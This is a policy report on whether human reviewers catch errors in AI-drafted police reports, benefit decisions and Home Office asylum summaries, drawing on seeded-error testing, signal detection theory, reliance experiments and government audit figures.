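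Few departments seem to have wanted the option. *Police Departments Shouldn't Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports* (Stanley, 2024) quotes Axon's chief executive as conceding that "most agencies are saying no, they wouldn't use it". In Colorado, Westword found that police in Frederick and Wheat Ridge used it, while Arvada and Westminster had disabled it. There is no national count. Some agencies have also switched off the tools that mark which reports AI wrote, according to documents covered in Marketplace's *Police departments are quietly disabling safeguards for AI-generated reports* (2025). EFF reports that, on at least three occasions, a bug let police officers get past the safeguards against submitting unread reports.

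Even where it is on, the setting is a very weak measure of whether officers check their drafts. A reader can spot a sentence about a squirrel spy ring without knowing anything about the incident, so deleting it shows that somebody skimmed the text but not that they compared it with the recording. "Bank pen" is the kind of small error that prosecutors in King County, Washington, think police officers will miss in review, which is partly why they refuse AI-written reports.

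Police officers also can't fail this check, because anyone who overlooks a planted sentence gets an error message and goes back to delete it. That keeps the planted sentences out of court, but the audit entries listed in the guide don't include how many the officer missed at first. Axon could turn the setting into a real test by planting plausible errors and logging which ones were still there at the first attempt to submit, while still blocking submission until the officer deletes them.

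### Good judgement and readiness to object

A catch rate alone can mislead, because an officer who objected to every draft would catch every error. Psychologists address this with signal detection theory, which separately measures a person's ability to tell two things apart and their readiness to say that something is there.

The calculation uses *H*, the share of wrong drafts an officer objects to, and *F*, the share of good drafts the same officer objects to. Each share is converted to a *z* score, its position on a standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 20% becomes −0.84. Then

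ability: *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

reluctance to object: *k* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Psychologists usually call the second measure the criterion and write it *c*, but this report already uses *c* for the catch rate. Suppose three officers each review 1,000 drafts, 50 of which are wrong.

| | Officer A | Officer B | Officer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts objected to (*H*) | 80% | 50% | 80% |
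| Good drafts objected to (*F*) | 20% | 4.6% | 4.6% |
| Ability (*d′*) | 1.68 | 1.68 | 2.52 |
| Reluctance to object (*k*) | 0 | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| Errors caught, out of 50 | 40 | 25 | 40 |
| Needless objections, out of 950 | 190 | 44 | 44 |

Officers A and B are equally good at telling right drafts from wrong ones, but B waits for stronger evidence before objecting, perhaps because each objection means half an hour of forms. A manager who looked only at seeded errors would rate A and C equally and put B last. Making objections easier might raise B's catch rate at once, but B would also object to more correct drafts. To match C, A would have to get better at telling the drafts apart, which might take training or more time with the file.

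The office has to include some drafts that experts have already confirmed as correct to measure *F*, which is how often officers object to such drafts. An objection to a correct draft takes time and delays the claimant, and it can spoil the decision unless the officer looks again and signs the draft unchanged. Buser and colleagues could not calculate *F* for the airport because screeners rejected many ordinary bags for good reasons, such as oversized bottles of liquid, and the system logged only the total number of rejections.

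### Why people miss rare errors

Most drafts from a good model are right, which makes the remaining errors harder to catch. In an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025), people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. A better model can still leave fewer missed errors overall. At these rates, people viewing 1,000 images would miss 35 of 500 targets in the first case and 3 of 10 in the second. But the higher miss rate is another reason why a catch rate measured with an old model won't hold for a more accurate one.

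*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one, by an average of 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from other things did not reliably change. Rarity therefore moves people from officer A towards officer B. The true shift may be smaller, since effects were largest in small studies and fewer than half of the eligible results came with enough data to use.

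*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (2017) describes several laboratory attempts to help people detect rare targets, including slowing them down and having two people search together. Detection improved only when researchers inserted bursts of trials with many targets and told people how they had done, but this also increased false alarms.

Becker and colleagues scattered the extra targets through the task, as an office would scatter seeded errors among drafts. Students looked for a T among Ls on 250 screens, 10% of which held a T. In one condition they also saw 50 extra screens that all held a T, and learned after each of these whether they had found it. In that condition they found more of the Ts on the ordinary screens too. False alarms did not rise, but they were so rare that a small increase would have been hard to see.

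In the next experiment, students looked for two targets, a T and an O, and for some of them every extra screen held the same letter. Those students got better at finding that letter but not the other. If officers respond in the same way, an office that plants only invented citations will train its staff to check citations, but they will keep missing omissions.

Seeding may also improve detection less than a second reader does. In a simulation of breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) found that inserted test images did not improve detection beyond what two screeners achieved.

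How often to seed errors depends on whether the office wants to measure its officers' performance or keep them alert. Airports plant images in 1 to 4% of bags. Becker and colleagues planted far more, raising the share of screens with a target from 10% to 25%. If an office's model gets 1% of drafts wrong, seeding errors in another 3% would quadruple the number its officers meet. That may well make them more alert, but the measured catch rate would then hold only while the seeding continues. The experiments used letters and pictures, so we don't know what rate suits people who compare a decision letter with a case file. Starting at 2 or 3% would keep the extra work small. A large office could then give some teams 1% and others 4%, and see which catch more of the real errors.

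Caruso and colleagues found that telling people after every trial whether they were right made them even more reluctant to report rare targets, probably because nearly all the feedback confirmed that there had been no target. It would be sensible to tell officers about each planted error, whether they caught or missed it, but not to congratulate them on every clean draft.

### Deciding the case again without the draft

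Seeded errors cover only the mistakes someone thought to plant. To find others, an office can have a second officer decide a random sample of cases from the file, without seeing the draft or the first decision. In an ordinary dip sample, the checker reads the finished letter and can be led by it, just as the first officer was by the draft. Stanley notes a similar problem with police reports, where the officer's memory is no longer separate evidence once AI writes the report from the camera's recording.

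When the two decisions differ, independent experts work out the right answer from the same file, and their answer becomes the reference decision against which the office marks both. Officers also disagree on hard cases without AI, so the office needs a baseline from pairs of officers who both worked without a draft. If those pairs disagree on 8% of files, and signed AI-assisted decisions differ from blind ones on 14%, the drafts probably account for much of the gap. The method is expensive, since every blind decision costs as much as a decision without AI. It also misses errors that both officers make, such as overlooking the same page.

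The office can also withhold the draft from a random share of cases and compare the results. Suppose officers refuse 40% of claims when they work alone and 48% when they start from a draft. Because the claims were assigned at random, the drafts must have caused the difference if the samples are large enough. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the office needs about 600 cases in each group. The comparison does not show which refusal rate is right, and drafts that cause equal numbers of wrong refusals and wrong grants would leave the rate unchanged, so experts still have to check a sample of decisions from each group for errors.

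An agency can use blind decisions to check the results of seeding, just as covert tests check the results from false images. If officers catch 80% of planted errors but blind decisions keep revealing real errors in letters they signed, the planted errors are too easy to catch.

### What staff may object to

Officers may resent being tricked by their employer. The office can address much of this objection by announcing the programme in advance, explaining its purpose, and keeping secret only which drafts contain planted errors. The screeners in Buser and colleagues' study knew about the false images, and their scores still predicted how they did in covert tests. Using closed cases also avoids delaying live claims while officers work on falsified drafts.

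The complaint about surveillance has more force. The European Union requires extra training for screeners who score below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalise staff based on their scores. An office that copied this would soon be judging people on too little evidence. An officer who reviews 20 drafts a day at a seeding rate of 3% sees three seeds a week, so it takes ten weeks to reach 30 seeds and about 71 weeks to reach the 214 that gave airport scores a reliability of 0.8. Fifty such officers see 150 seeds a week, so the office can reach the 370 it needs in under three weeks. Seeding is therefore much better suited to judging an office than a person. Bad luck is very unlikely to explain an officer catching only 2 of 30 seeds, but the office should first check how many files that officer had to clear.

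Fake-looking seeds are a practical problem. If the model always writes "40 metres" and a planted error reads "400m", officers will learn to spot the formatting. The office can take seeds from the model's past mistakes and retire those that nearly everyone catches. It can also occasionally ask officers to guess which errors in a list of real and planted ones were planted, and make the seeds more realistic if officers can tell the difference.

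Officers may also start hunting for seeds instead of judging cases. This matters little if the seeds resemble the model's real errors, because finding them then takes the same work as checking a draft. It becomes a problem when the seeds are all of one type, as with the letters T and O, or when an officer finds one and stops reading. Airport screeners may make a similar mistake by assuming that a bag is safe once the system confirms that its image contains no planted weapon. An office can return every seeded draft for a full second review. It can also occasionally plant a seed in a draft that contains a real error, to see whether the officer keeps reading after finding one of the two.

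## How often do people catch wrong machine suggestions in experiments?

An office that plants errors in drafts can measure how often its own officers catch them. Researchers have run similar tests outside offices by giving people machine suggestions that the researchers knew were right or wrong. Catch rates in these experiments range from under 20% to over 80%, and much of the difference depends on what people had to know to see the error.

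*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants read predictions of teachers' performance that contradicted other evidence about the same teachers. Some were told that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a human expert had. The first group did not follow the prediction more often, so the experiments did not show that people defer to algorithms more than to human experts.

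The second experiment repeated this result and also varied the teachers' ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. This effect, which the researchers call selective adherence, was about as strong for human advice as for algorithmic advice. In the third experiment, 1,345 civil servants showed neither pattern. They took part soon after a national scandal over childcare benefits, in which the authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results, and the researchers suspect the scandal had made them more alert to discrimination.

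These experiments compared a machine's advice with a person's and found that people followed bad advice no more readily when it came from a machine. This does not show that people resisted bad advice. For an office that signs AI drafts, the more important question is how often bad suggestions lead people into errors they would otherwise have avoided. Answering it requires a comparison group that gets no suggestions.

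### Food-benefit questions in Los Angeles

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports such an experiment with 125 nonprofit caseworkers. They help people apply for SNAP, the American food-benefits programme, but government officials decide the applications. The caseworkers are therefore not officers in the sense used here, though like officers they apply complicated rules to one person's circumstances.

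The questions came from a benchmark of 770 multiple-choice items. GPT-4 wrote them from federal data on mistakes that state agencies had made, specialist auditors revised them, and at least two auditors confirmed each answer. In one question, a client wants to deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. The deduction is valid only if the client is over 60 or disabled.

Each caseworker answered 45 questions without looking anything up. A control group of 31 saw only the questions. The other 94 also saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question, and the researchers varied the share of correct suggestions from 53% to 100%. Language models wrote all the suggestions, but the researchers and auditors picked the most helpful correct answer and the most plausible wrong one for each question, so the errors were harder to spot than a typical chatbot's.

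The last column of this table gives the score caseworkers would have got by copying every suggestion, calculated from the number of caseworkers at each level.

| Suggestions | Caseworkers' accuracy | Accuracy from copying |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | – |
| Poor (53–73% correct) | 57.1% | 63% |
| Medium (80–93% correct) | 73.2% | 87% |
| Good (96–100% correct) | 76.3% | 98% |

Even poor suggestions helped a little, because the questions were hard and the caseworkers got only half of them right on their own. But these averages combine the benefit of correct suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. To separate the two, Gosciak and colleagues looked at the 35 questions for which they had a plausible wrong suggestion.

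| Share answered correctly | No suggestion | Wrong suggestion | Correct suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 75% | 29.7% | 85.4% |
| Medium questions | 53.9% | 22.2% | 79.1% |
| Hard questions | 22.4% | 13.2% | 67.7% |
| All 35 | 38% | 18.5% | 72.9% |

Caseworkers shown a wrong suggestion gave the right answer 18.5% of the time. This is the trial's closest measure to a catch rate, but it is a poor measure of how carefully they checked. Most would have answered the hard questions wrong anyway, and the measure also counts caseworkers as failing if they distrusted the suggestion but picked a different wrong answer.

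The easy questions are better evidence of over-reliance, meaning that people accept a machine's answer when they should reject it. Caseworkers answered three-quarters of these questions correctly without help, but fewer than a third correctly after a wrong suggestion. Most of those who followed a wrong suggestion probably knew enough to reject it.

The size of this drop is uncertain for two reasons. Only four of the 35 questions were easy, and the researchers decided which ones were easy after the trial, from the control group's own scores. Some questions will have counted as easy because the control group was lucky on them, which exaggerates the drop. Wrong suggestions also lowered accuracy on three questions that avoid this problem because the researchers had chosen them in advance for everyone to answer. Accuracy on those was 58.1% with no suggestion, 24.7% after a wrong one and 81.7%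 after a correct one.

Caseworkers did worst when the answer depended on the client's details, as in the question about medical travel. They got 33.1% of these questions right without help and 6.9% after a wrong suggestion, compared with 50.6% and 20.2% for other questions. Only four questions were like this, but they most resemble administrative decisions, where an officer has to notice that a general rule doesn't fit the person in the file.

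Caseworkers spent about as long on each question with suggestions as without them (medians of about 37 and 38 seconds), and the two groups reported similar mental effort. An office that looked only at review times would have seen no sign that people were accepting wrong answers.

### Right answers that caseworkers turned down

People also sometimes reject correct suggestions, which researchers call under-reliance. When every suggestion was correct, caseworkers got 65% of the hard questions right, compared with 22% in the control group. Caseworkers who copied every suggestion would have scored 100%. Gosciak and colleagues call this an "AI underreliance plateau", because caseworkers' scores levelled off as the chatbot kept improving. They consider it a much bigger problem than over-reliance, given how accurate chatbots are becoming.

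The formula for the final error rate shows why. Across all questions in the trial, caseworkers gave the right answer after 18.5% of wrong suggestions and 78.7% of correct ones. If we treat the suggestions as drafts, the catch rate *c* is 18.5% and the spoil rate *s* is 21.3%. Suppose these rates also held for a chatbot that is right 95% of the time.

| Per 1,000 questions | Suggestions | Wrong final answers |
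|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions | 50 | 41 |
| Correct suggestions | 950 | 202 |
| Total | 1,000 | 243 |

People would give 243 wrong answers, more than four-fifths of them by overruling a chatbot that was right. If they copied every chatbot answer, they would give 50 wrong answers.

In general, review reduces errors only if the errors that people remove outnumber the errors that they add:

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *s*

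At the rates in this trial, that requires more than 53% of the suggestions to be wrong. If 5% of an office's drafts are wrong and officers catch 60% of the wrong ones, review does more good than harm as long as officers spoil fewer than about 3.2% of the correct drafts.

The trial does not justify ending the review of drafts. The caseworkers answered from memory, on questions chosen for their difficulty, and scored 49% without the chatbot. An officer with the file, the policy manual and years of practice on one type of claim should introduce errors into far fewer correct drafts. The caseworkers also had to choose an answer each time, so agreeing with the chatbot took as much effort as disagreeing. When an officer receives a finished letter, signing it is easiest. This probably makes under-reliance less common in an office than in the trial, and over-reliance more common.

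If a model misreads a rule, it may do so in every similar case, and officers who accept its drafts will repeat the error for everyone affected. People's own mistakes tend to be more scattered. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research on text labelling that found this difference between labels that started from a machine's suggestion and labels people made alone. A smaller number of errors could therefore still be worse if they all fall on one group of claimants.

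Caseworkers seem to have had less trouble trusting the chatbot in general than knowing when to trust it. Gosciak and colleagues think that caseworkers turned down correct answers because they didn't trust the chatbot, but on average caseworkers believed that about 76% of the suggestions were correct. This belief had almost no correlation (0.04) with how many actually were correct, and caseworkers did not follow good chatbots significantly more often than poor ones. The more often a caseworker had agreed with earlier suggestions, the more likely they were to agree with the next one. Each caseworker seems to have agreed at a habitual rate that barely changed with the quality of the suggestions.

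Telling such people to trust the machine more would make them accept more wrong answers as well as more correct ones. In this trial that would still have helped overall, because most of the chatbots were more accurate than caseworkers working alone, and caseworkers who rated the chatbot more highly scored better. In an office where officers know more than the model, the same advice would increase errors. Gosciak and colleagues suggest showing word-for-word policy citations beside each answer, which the trial did not test. This would help people tell good suggestions from bad ones if they have time to read the citations.

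### Errors that need knowledge to find

The experiment by Beck and colleagues was much larger and much simpler. They asked 2,784 online workers in the United States to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. Each screen showed a table and a figure, and the worker marked the figure correct or incorrect. The researchers told workers in the instructions that an AI had extracted the figures from the tables, but had actually prepared them by hand, imitating mistakes that language models had made on the same kind of table.

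Everyone saw ten figures, of which the researchers scored the last seven. Four of these were wrong. How often people noticed depended heavily on the type of error:

- They caught 82% of figures with wrong digits.
- They caught about 77% of figures that came from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions.
- They caught only 31% of figures that were wrong under the rules for what to count, which the instructions explained and the screen repeated.

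In the first two cases, a worker only had to find the right cell in the table and compare two numbers. In the third, the number on the screen matched one in the table, and the worker had to understand why it was the wrong one to use. An officer checking a draft can face either kind of error. If a letter gives a claimant's income as £1,400 and the payslip shows £1,040, the officer can catch the error by comparing the two. If the letter correctly copies £1,400 from the payslip but that figure includes a payment the rules exclude, the officer has to know the rules to catch the error.

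Lack of knowledge also led people to reject correct figures. One table, from BlackBerry, gave two figures for the same kind of emissions, calculated in different ways. The suggested figure was correct, but only 21% of workers accepted it. Reviewers like these would spoil nearly four in five correct drafts on this point, however careful they were. The researchers say that a different table would have suited untrained workers better.

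Beck and colleagues also tested three features of the task, including the effort needed to object. Half of the workers had to type in the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong. They objected less often, so they missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was no lower (68%, against 66% for the others). The paper's abstract presents the extra work as reducing engagement, which sounds worse than this result. In signal detection terms, these workers were more reluctant to object but no worse at telling right figures from wrong ones.

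For an office, the effect on accuracy depends on how many drafts are wrong. In this experiment, more than half of the scored figures were wrong. When only a few drafts are wrong, reducing needless objections may prevent more wrong decisions than the missed errors cause. But a wrong refusal can harm a claimant far more than a needless objection, which may only lead to a second look, so the office has to count the two separately.

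The other two features made no meaningful difference. Half the workers were offered a £0.75 bonus for finishing in the most accurate tenth, but they did no better than the rest. The bonus may have been too small, or the workers may already have been trying as hard as they could. People whose first three figures were all wrong caught about as many later errors as people whose first three were all correct. The caseworkers in Los Angeles similarly failed to adjust to a poor chatbot.

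Attitudes to AI mattered more. Among the about 1,200 workers who had answered a survey on the subject a week earlier, those with a less favourable view of AI caught more of the errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. In Los Angeles, by contrast, people who thought better of the chatbot scored higher. The difference may reflect how good the suggestions were, since scepticism helps when most suggestions are wrong and trust helps when most are right. An office that picked sceptical reviewers because of the emissions experiment could end up with more correct drafts spoiled.

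No group worked without suggestions, so the experiment cannot show how many errors the suggestions caused. Someone who was counted as accepting a wrong figure might have chosen the same figure without the suggestion.

### When either answer is defensible

Two careful officers could reasonably disagree on many administrative decisions. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested how machine advice affects this kind of judgement in hiring. They asked 528 people to choose three of five job applicants to interview, with four minutes to read all the CVs. Four applicants were qualified, two of them white men and two Black, Asian or Hispanic men, and a panel had rated their work histories as about equally good. The fifth was plainly unqualified.

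Because participants had to pick three people, anyone who avoided the unqualified applicant ended up with either two white applicants or two non-white ones. For each condition, the researchers estimated how likely a participant was to choose mostly white applicants. These are the results for well-paid jobs, such as construction manager:

| AI recommendations | Share favouring white applicants | Participants who chose mostly white applicants |
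|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3% |
| Neutral | 50% | 48.8% |
| Moderately biased towards white applicants | 73.7% | 75.0% |
| Only white applicants | 100% | 90.4% |
| Moderately biased towards non-white applicants | 26.3% | 25.0% |
| Only non-white applicants | 0% | 9.3% |

In the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), participants mirrored the AI's recommendations when the bias was moderate and held back slightly only when the recommendations all went one way. Even participants who rated the recommendations as poor were about 45 points less likely to choose mostly white applicants for well-paid jobs when the AI recommended only non-white ones.

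The experiment doesn't measure a catch rate, because no recommendation of a qualified applicant was wrong. When applicants are equally good, following the advice is a reasonable way to break a tie, so nobody could fault a single choice on its merits. The bias is visible only across many choices. In a benefits office, an expert who re-examined borderline refusals one at a time might find nothing wrong with any of them, even if the drafts had tipped most of the borderline cases in one group towards refusal. Testing reviewers with seeded errors wouldn't reveal this either, but the office could find it by comparing each group's outcomes with and without drafts.

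The participants were members of the public, although many had some hiring experience. Wilson and colleagues also left out 345 of 2,300 trials because the participant had chosen the unqualified applicant, whom the AI never recommended. This was a sensible way to screen out inattentive participants, but an office's results will include the decisions of its inattentive officers.

### How close the experiments come to signing a draft

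The four sets of experiments differ from an office, and from one another, in several ways that affect the results.

| Task | Participants | Type of answer | How often the machine was wrong | Consequences of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging teachers | Dutch citizens and civil servants | A judgement after reading a prediction | Predictions contradicted other evidence | None |
| Food-benefit questions | Nonprofit caseworkers | Multiple choice | 0–47% of suggestions | None for any client |
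| Emissions figures | Online workers | Correct or incorrect | 4 of the 7 scored figures | Loss of a small bonus, for half of them |
| Choosing applicants | Online participants | Three out of five people | No clear errors | None |

None of these experiments asked officials or lawyers to review a full draft containing known errors. The closest are the food-benefit trial, because its participants knew the subject, and the emissions experiment, because its participants had to approve or correct work the machine had supposedly already done.

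Results may depend heavily on who takes part. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited people from Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs and gave them tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Among studies in which experts did tasks close to their real work, three found much weaker evidence of automation bias and four found none. This pattern suggests that experiments with the public exaggerate how often professionals follow bad advice, though the counts are approximate because the survey's subtotals for the nine studies add up to ten.

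The caseworkers in Los Angeles had four years' experience on average, yet wrong suggestions still misled them badly. However, they said that only about half of the questions resembled situations they met in their daily work. An officer who decides the same type of claim every day is more of an expert than they were, and would probably catch more than 18.5% of wrong drafts. How many more is unknown, and deadlines in a real office could lower the rate.

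Multiple-choice questions make the task easier for the model and for the person checking its answers. When the researchers gave 89 of the questions to a real chatbot built for these caseworkers, it got 85% right with answer options and 76% right without them, partly because it focused on irrelevant details in its free-text answers. A caseworker given four or five options can also see the alternatives to the chatbot's answer at once, whereas an officer checking a decision letter has to work out which of its many statements might be wrong and what should replace them.

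Errors were also far more common in the experiments than they should be in an office with a good model. About three-quarters of the wrong suggestions in the food-benefit trial went to the 26 caseworkers with the least accurate chatbots. The 15 caseworkers whose chatbot made a single mistake saw it near the end, at question 43 or 44. That is closer to office conditions, but 15 answers are too few to estimate a catch rate. Since people miss a larger share of rare targets, the trial's overall catch rate may overstate how often people would catch errors from a model that is nearly always right.

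The result also depends on which answers are treated as correct. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), 51 people labelled medical images with and without AI help. Measured against the original labels, their accuracy rose from 60.4% to 65.3% with AI. Measured against an independent radiologist standard on the 27 unambiguous images, it rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, so part of the apparent benefit came from using the original labels as the standard. This is less of a concern for the food-benefit questions because of the auditors' double-checking, but an office that takes its reference decisions from past AI-assisted cases could easily count agreement with the model as accuracy.

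The direction of these effects is more useful than their size to someone who signs drafts. Wrong suggestions can lead experienced people away from answers they would otherwise have got right, people find copying mistakes far more easily than misapplied rules, and they object less often when objecting takes more work. The percentages do not transfer to other settings, so an office would be guessing if it assumed its reviewers would catch 82% of errors because online workers noticed wrong digits, or 18.5% because caseworkers struggled with hard questions.

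The experiments also don't measure how often people catch omissions, because no participant had to notice that something was missing. Every suggestion in the food-benefit trial proposed an answer, and every emissions figure was on the screen for participants to compare with the table.

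## What do records from working government offices show?

Experiments with online workers and nonprofit caseworkers can't measure how often reviewers in a particular office catch errors, so it helps to look at an office that already uses AI drafts. The Home Office's two asylum tools are covered in an official evaluation, answers to Parliament, freedom of information disclosures and an inspection of the teams that use them. These records include several estimates of how often the tools' summaries are faulty, but no estimate of how often officers notice the faults.

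### The 2024 pilots

Asylum Case Summarisation summarises interview transcripts, which can be 50 pages or longer, and Asylum Policy Search answers questions using the department's country notes. Open Rights Group reports that both tools use GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that newer ones surpassed long ago.

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes small trials that compared officers who had a tool with colleagues who did not. The summary trial ran in two eight-week phases, both in the same two units, and the policy search trial ran in two other units. The department chose all four units because they were available.

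| | Summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Officers with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Officers without it | 15, then 15 | 30 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Officers interviewed afterwards | 11 | 10 |

Officers using the tool saved an average of 23 minutes, or 32%, when reviewing the transcript, which implies that the average review time fell from about 72 minutes to about 49. Officers logged their own cases, and the Home Office did not report how it had divided the officers between the groups. If keener or faster officers got the tool, part of the saving was due to them rather than the tool.

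To compare decision quality, officials re-examined a dip sample from each group and recorded the results in Calibre, the department's quality assurance system. A similar share of decisions passed in both groups, and the checkers attributed none of the failures to the summary tool. The Home Office concluded that the tool "did not impact on decision quality".

That conclusion is too strong. The evaluation gives neither the size of the dip sample nor the shares of decisions that met the standard. Even if officials had re-examined all 429 cases logged in the summary trial, and roughly half of the decisions met the standard, a gap of less than about 11 percentage points between the two groups could plausibly have been due to chance. The check could therefore easily have missed a tool that made one decision in 20 fail the standard.

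### The faulty summaries that officers never saw

The main problem, which a larger sample would not have fixed, was that officers saw only summaries that had already passed an accuracy check. Technical specialists, who advise officers and check their work, reviewed every summary first and judged 9% to be inaccurate or missing information. The department withdrew those summaries, and officers decided those cases in the usual way.

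This protected the claimants, but it also removed the wrong drafts needed to measure officers' catch rate. Without those drafts, the final error rate depends only on the spoil rate, *s*. The similar scores in the two groups are therefore weak evidence that good summaries don't lead officers into bad decisions, and no evidence about what happens when a summary is bad.

The Home Office could have used the withdrawn summaries as seeded errors by attaching them to copies of closed cases and counting how many errors officers corrected. The summaries were well suited to this because they were real mistakes by the department's own model, and specialists had already identified what was wrong with them. If the 334 logged cases were the 91% that remained after the withdrawals, specialists had removed about 33 summaries. With that many, the result would have had a margin of error of about 17 percentage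 points either way, but it would have distinguished an office that catches most errors from one that catches few.

Instead, the evaluators explored over-reliance through interviews. None of the 11 officers they interviewed about the summary tool felt that it had influenced, or could influence, their decisions, since it did not replace any stage of the process. They may have been right, but people cannot report an error they failed to notice, and the caseworkers in Los Angeles reported no change in mental effort when wrong suggestions were lowering their scores.

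Of the 26 survey respondents, only 42% (about 11 people) thought the summary gave them the right amount of information, and 23% (about six) were not fully confident in it. Some interviewees said the summaries did not show where in the transcript each fact came from. The designers had left references out of the pilot version to keep it technically simple. An officer who doubted a sentence had to search the transcript for it, which slowed every check.

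For policy search, the evaluation doesn't mention any screening of answers before officers saw them, so officers may well have seen wrong ones. It reports only users' opinions of the answers. Officers said the tool gave enough information and references for 82% of queries, and 79% of survey respondents were confident that it represented the country notes accurately. The department has not published a check of sample answers against the notes, and nobody appears to have done one.

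Outsiders are unlikely to get the missing figures soon. In *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (ICO, 2026), the Information Commissioner, who rules on disputed freedom of information requests, decided that the Home Office could withhold requested material about the evaluation of the pilots. The Commissioner applied exemptions for policy still in development and for information that others had provided in confidence.

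### What live checks have found

The summary tool became operational on 27 April 2026, according to *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament by Alex Norris (2026), then the minister for border security and asylum. Specialists now check a sample of summaries instead of clearing every one beforehand. The Home Office disclosed the results of these checks in response to a freedom of information request about quality assurance after the rollout.

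According to Illingworth's account of the disclosure, specialists had checked 203 summaries, of which 139 passed and 45 failed. Any summary that fails, or that a specialist flags, goes to a second review. Second reviewers had examined 56 summaries and failed 30.

The first-stage results leave 19 summaries that neither passed nor failed. Of the 56 summaries that reached second review, only 45 had failed, so at least 11 must have been there because someone flagged them. If those 11 came from the 19, eight remain unexplained. They may have been waiting for a second review or lacked a recorded result, but the published figures don't show which.

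The share of faulty summaries depends on how one counts these cases:

| Method of counting | Faulty summaries | Share of 203 |
|---|---|---|
| Failed at second review | 30 | 15% |
| Failed at first review | 45 | 22% |
| Everything that did not pass at first | 64 | 32% |

If all 45 first-stage failures went to second review, the second reviewers cleared at least 15, or one in three. Specialists evidently disagree about what counts as a bad summary. Chance also makes the failure rate uncertain. If the specialists picked summaries at random, 45 failures in 203 are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from 17% to 28%.

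Critics have focused on how few summaries the specialists checked. Illingworth estimates that the department handled about 70,000 cases over the four months, which would make 203 about 0.3% of them. Open Rights Group describes this as 0.3% of all generated summaries, but the Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries the tool produced, and some cases handled in a given month may not have needed a new one. The percentage also matters less than it seems, because a random sample of 203 gives nearly the same precision whether it comes from 7,000 summaries or 70,000. But checking so few does little to protect individuals, since almost every faulty summary goes to an officer without a specialist having seen it.

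Officers can report a bad summary to a dedicated inbox, which received seven reports in four months. Specialists had found 45 failures in just 203 summaries, so officers reported very few of the faults. But dividing seven by the number of faulty summaries would not give a catch rate, because an officer who spots a mistake may ignore the summary and work from the transcript without reporting it.

### Why 22% may not be worse than 9%

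Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* quotes the campaign group's conclusion that the live failure rates of 22% and 15% were "significantly higher" than the pilot's 9%. The group also acknowledged that it was unclear how specialists decide what fails, which undermines the comparison.

In the pilot, specialists removed summaries that were inaccurate or missing information. For live checks, the Home Office uses a form with five criteria, only two of which can fail a summary. A summary fails if it is "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or if it scores 2 or below for consistency, meaning factual agreement with the interview. Specialists also score relevance, which covers whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a low relevance score alone cannot fail a summary.

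A summary might be accurate in every line but leave out a husband's threat to kill the claimant. In the pilot, specialists could have removed it for missing information. On the live form it can pass, unless the specialist decides that the omission makes it useless for orientation. This difference would tend to make the live failure rate lower than the pilot's. But a complete and accurate summary that is badly organised might fail for usefulness on the live form when it would have passed in the pilot, and that would raise the live rate.

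So the two figures don't show whether the tool got worse or held steady, and the live rate could be even higher under the pilot's rules. The Home Office could find out by having the same specialists mark one batch of summaries under both sets of rules. It could also publish the relevance scores it already collects, which would give the first estimate of how often live summaries omit something important.

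Those scores matter more than the headline failure rate because the form penalises omissions less than other errors, and omissions are the errors officers are least likely to catch.

### The duty to read everything

Ministers have mostly answered questions about the summaries' accuracy by citing the officer's role in the decision. An MP asked what the Home Office was doing to keep inaccurate or incomplete summaries from reaching caseworkers. Norris replied that the tool cannot decide a claim and that officers must read all the evidence and case notes before deciding one. He added that the department's quality checks assess whether the officer considered all the documents. Asked separately about error rates, Norris repeated the pilot's results.

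A faulty summary should do little harm if officers read everything, but the time saving suggests that they don't. Illingworth points out that officers saved the 23 minutes by spending less time on the transcript, and argues that the summary saves time only to the extent that it replaces the record.

Officers may save time with the tool without neglecting the transcript. The Home Office designed it partly to help officers refamiliarise themselves with a case, and some said it worked as a refresher. An officer who has read a transcript once, or who conducted the interview, may save 23 minutes by not rereading it before writing the decision. Someone who knows the outline may also read faster. The pilot's time logs can't be used to tell these officers from ones who skipped pages, so the saving is a reason to test whether officers read the transcript, but it doesn't prove that they don't.

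The quality checks don't provide that test. A checker can see whether a decision letter deals with each document, but an officer can mention an interview after reading only its summary. The mandatory monthly check covers whether officers considered the evidence, but not the summary itself. Norris's successor, Anna Turley, confirmed this in August, according to Illingworth. Open Rights Group claims that summaries have no quality assurance, but this overlooks the specialists' 203 checks.

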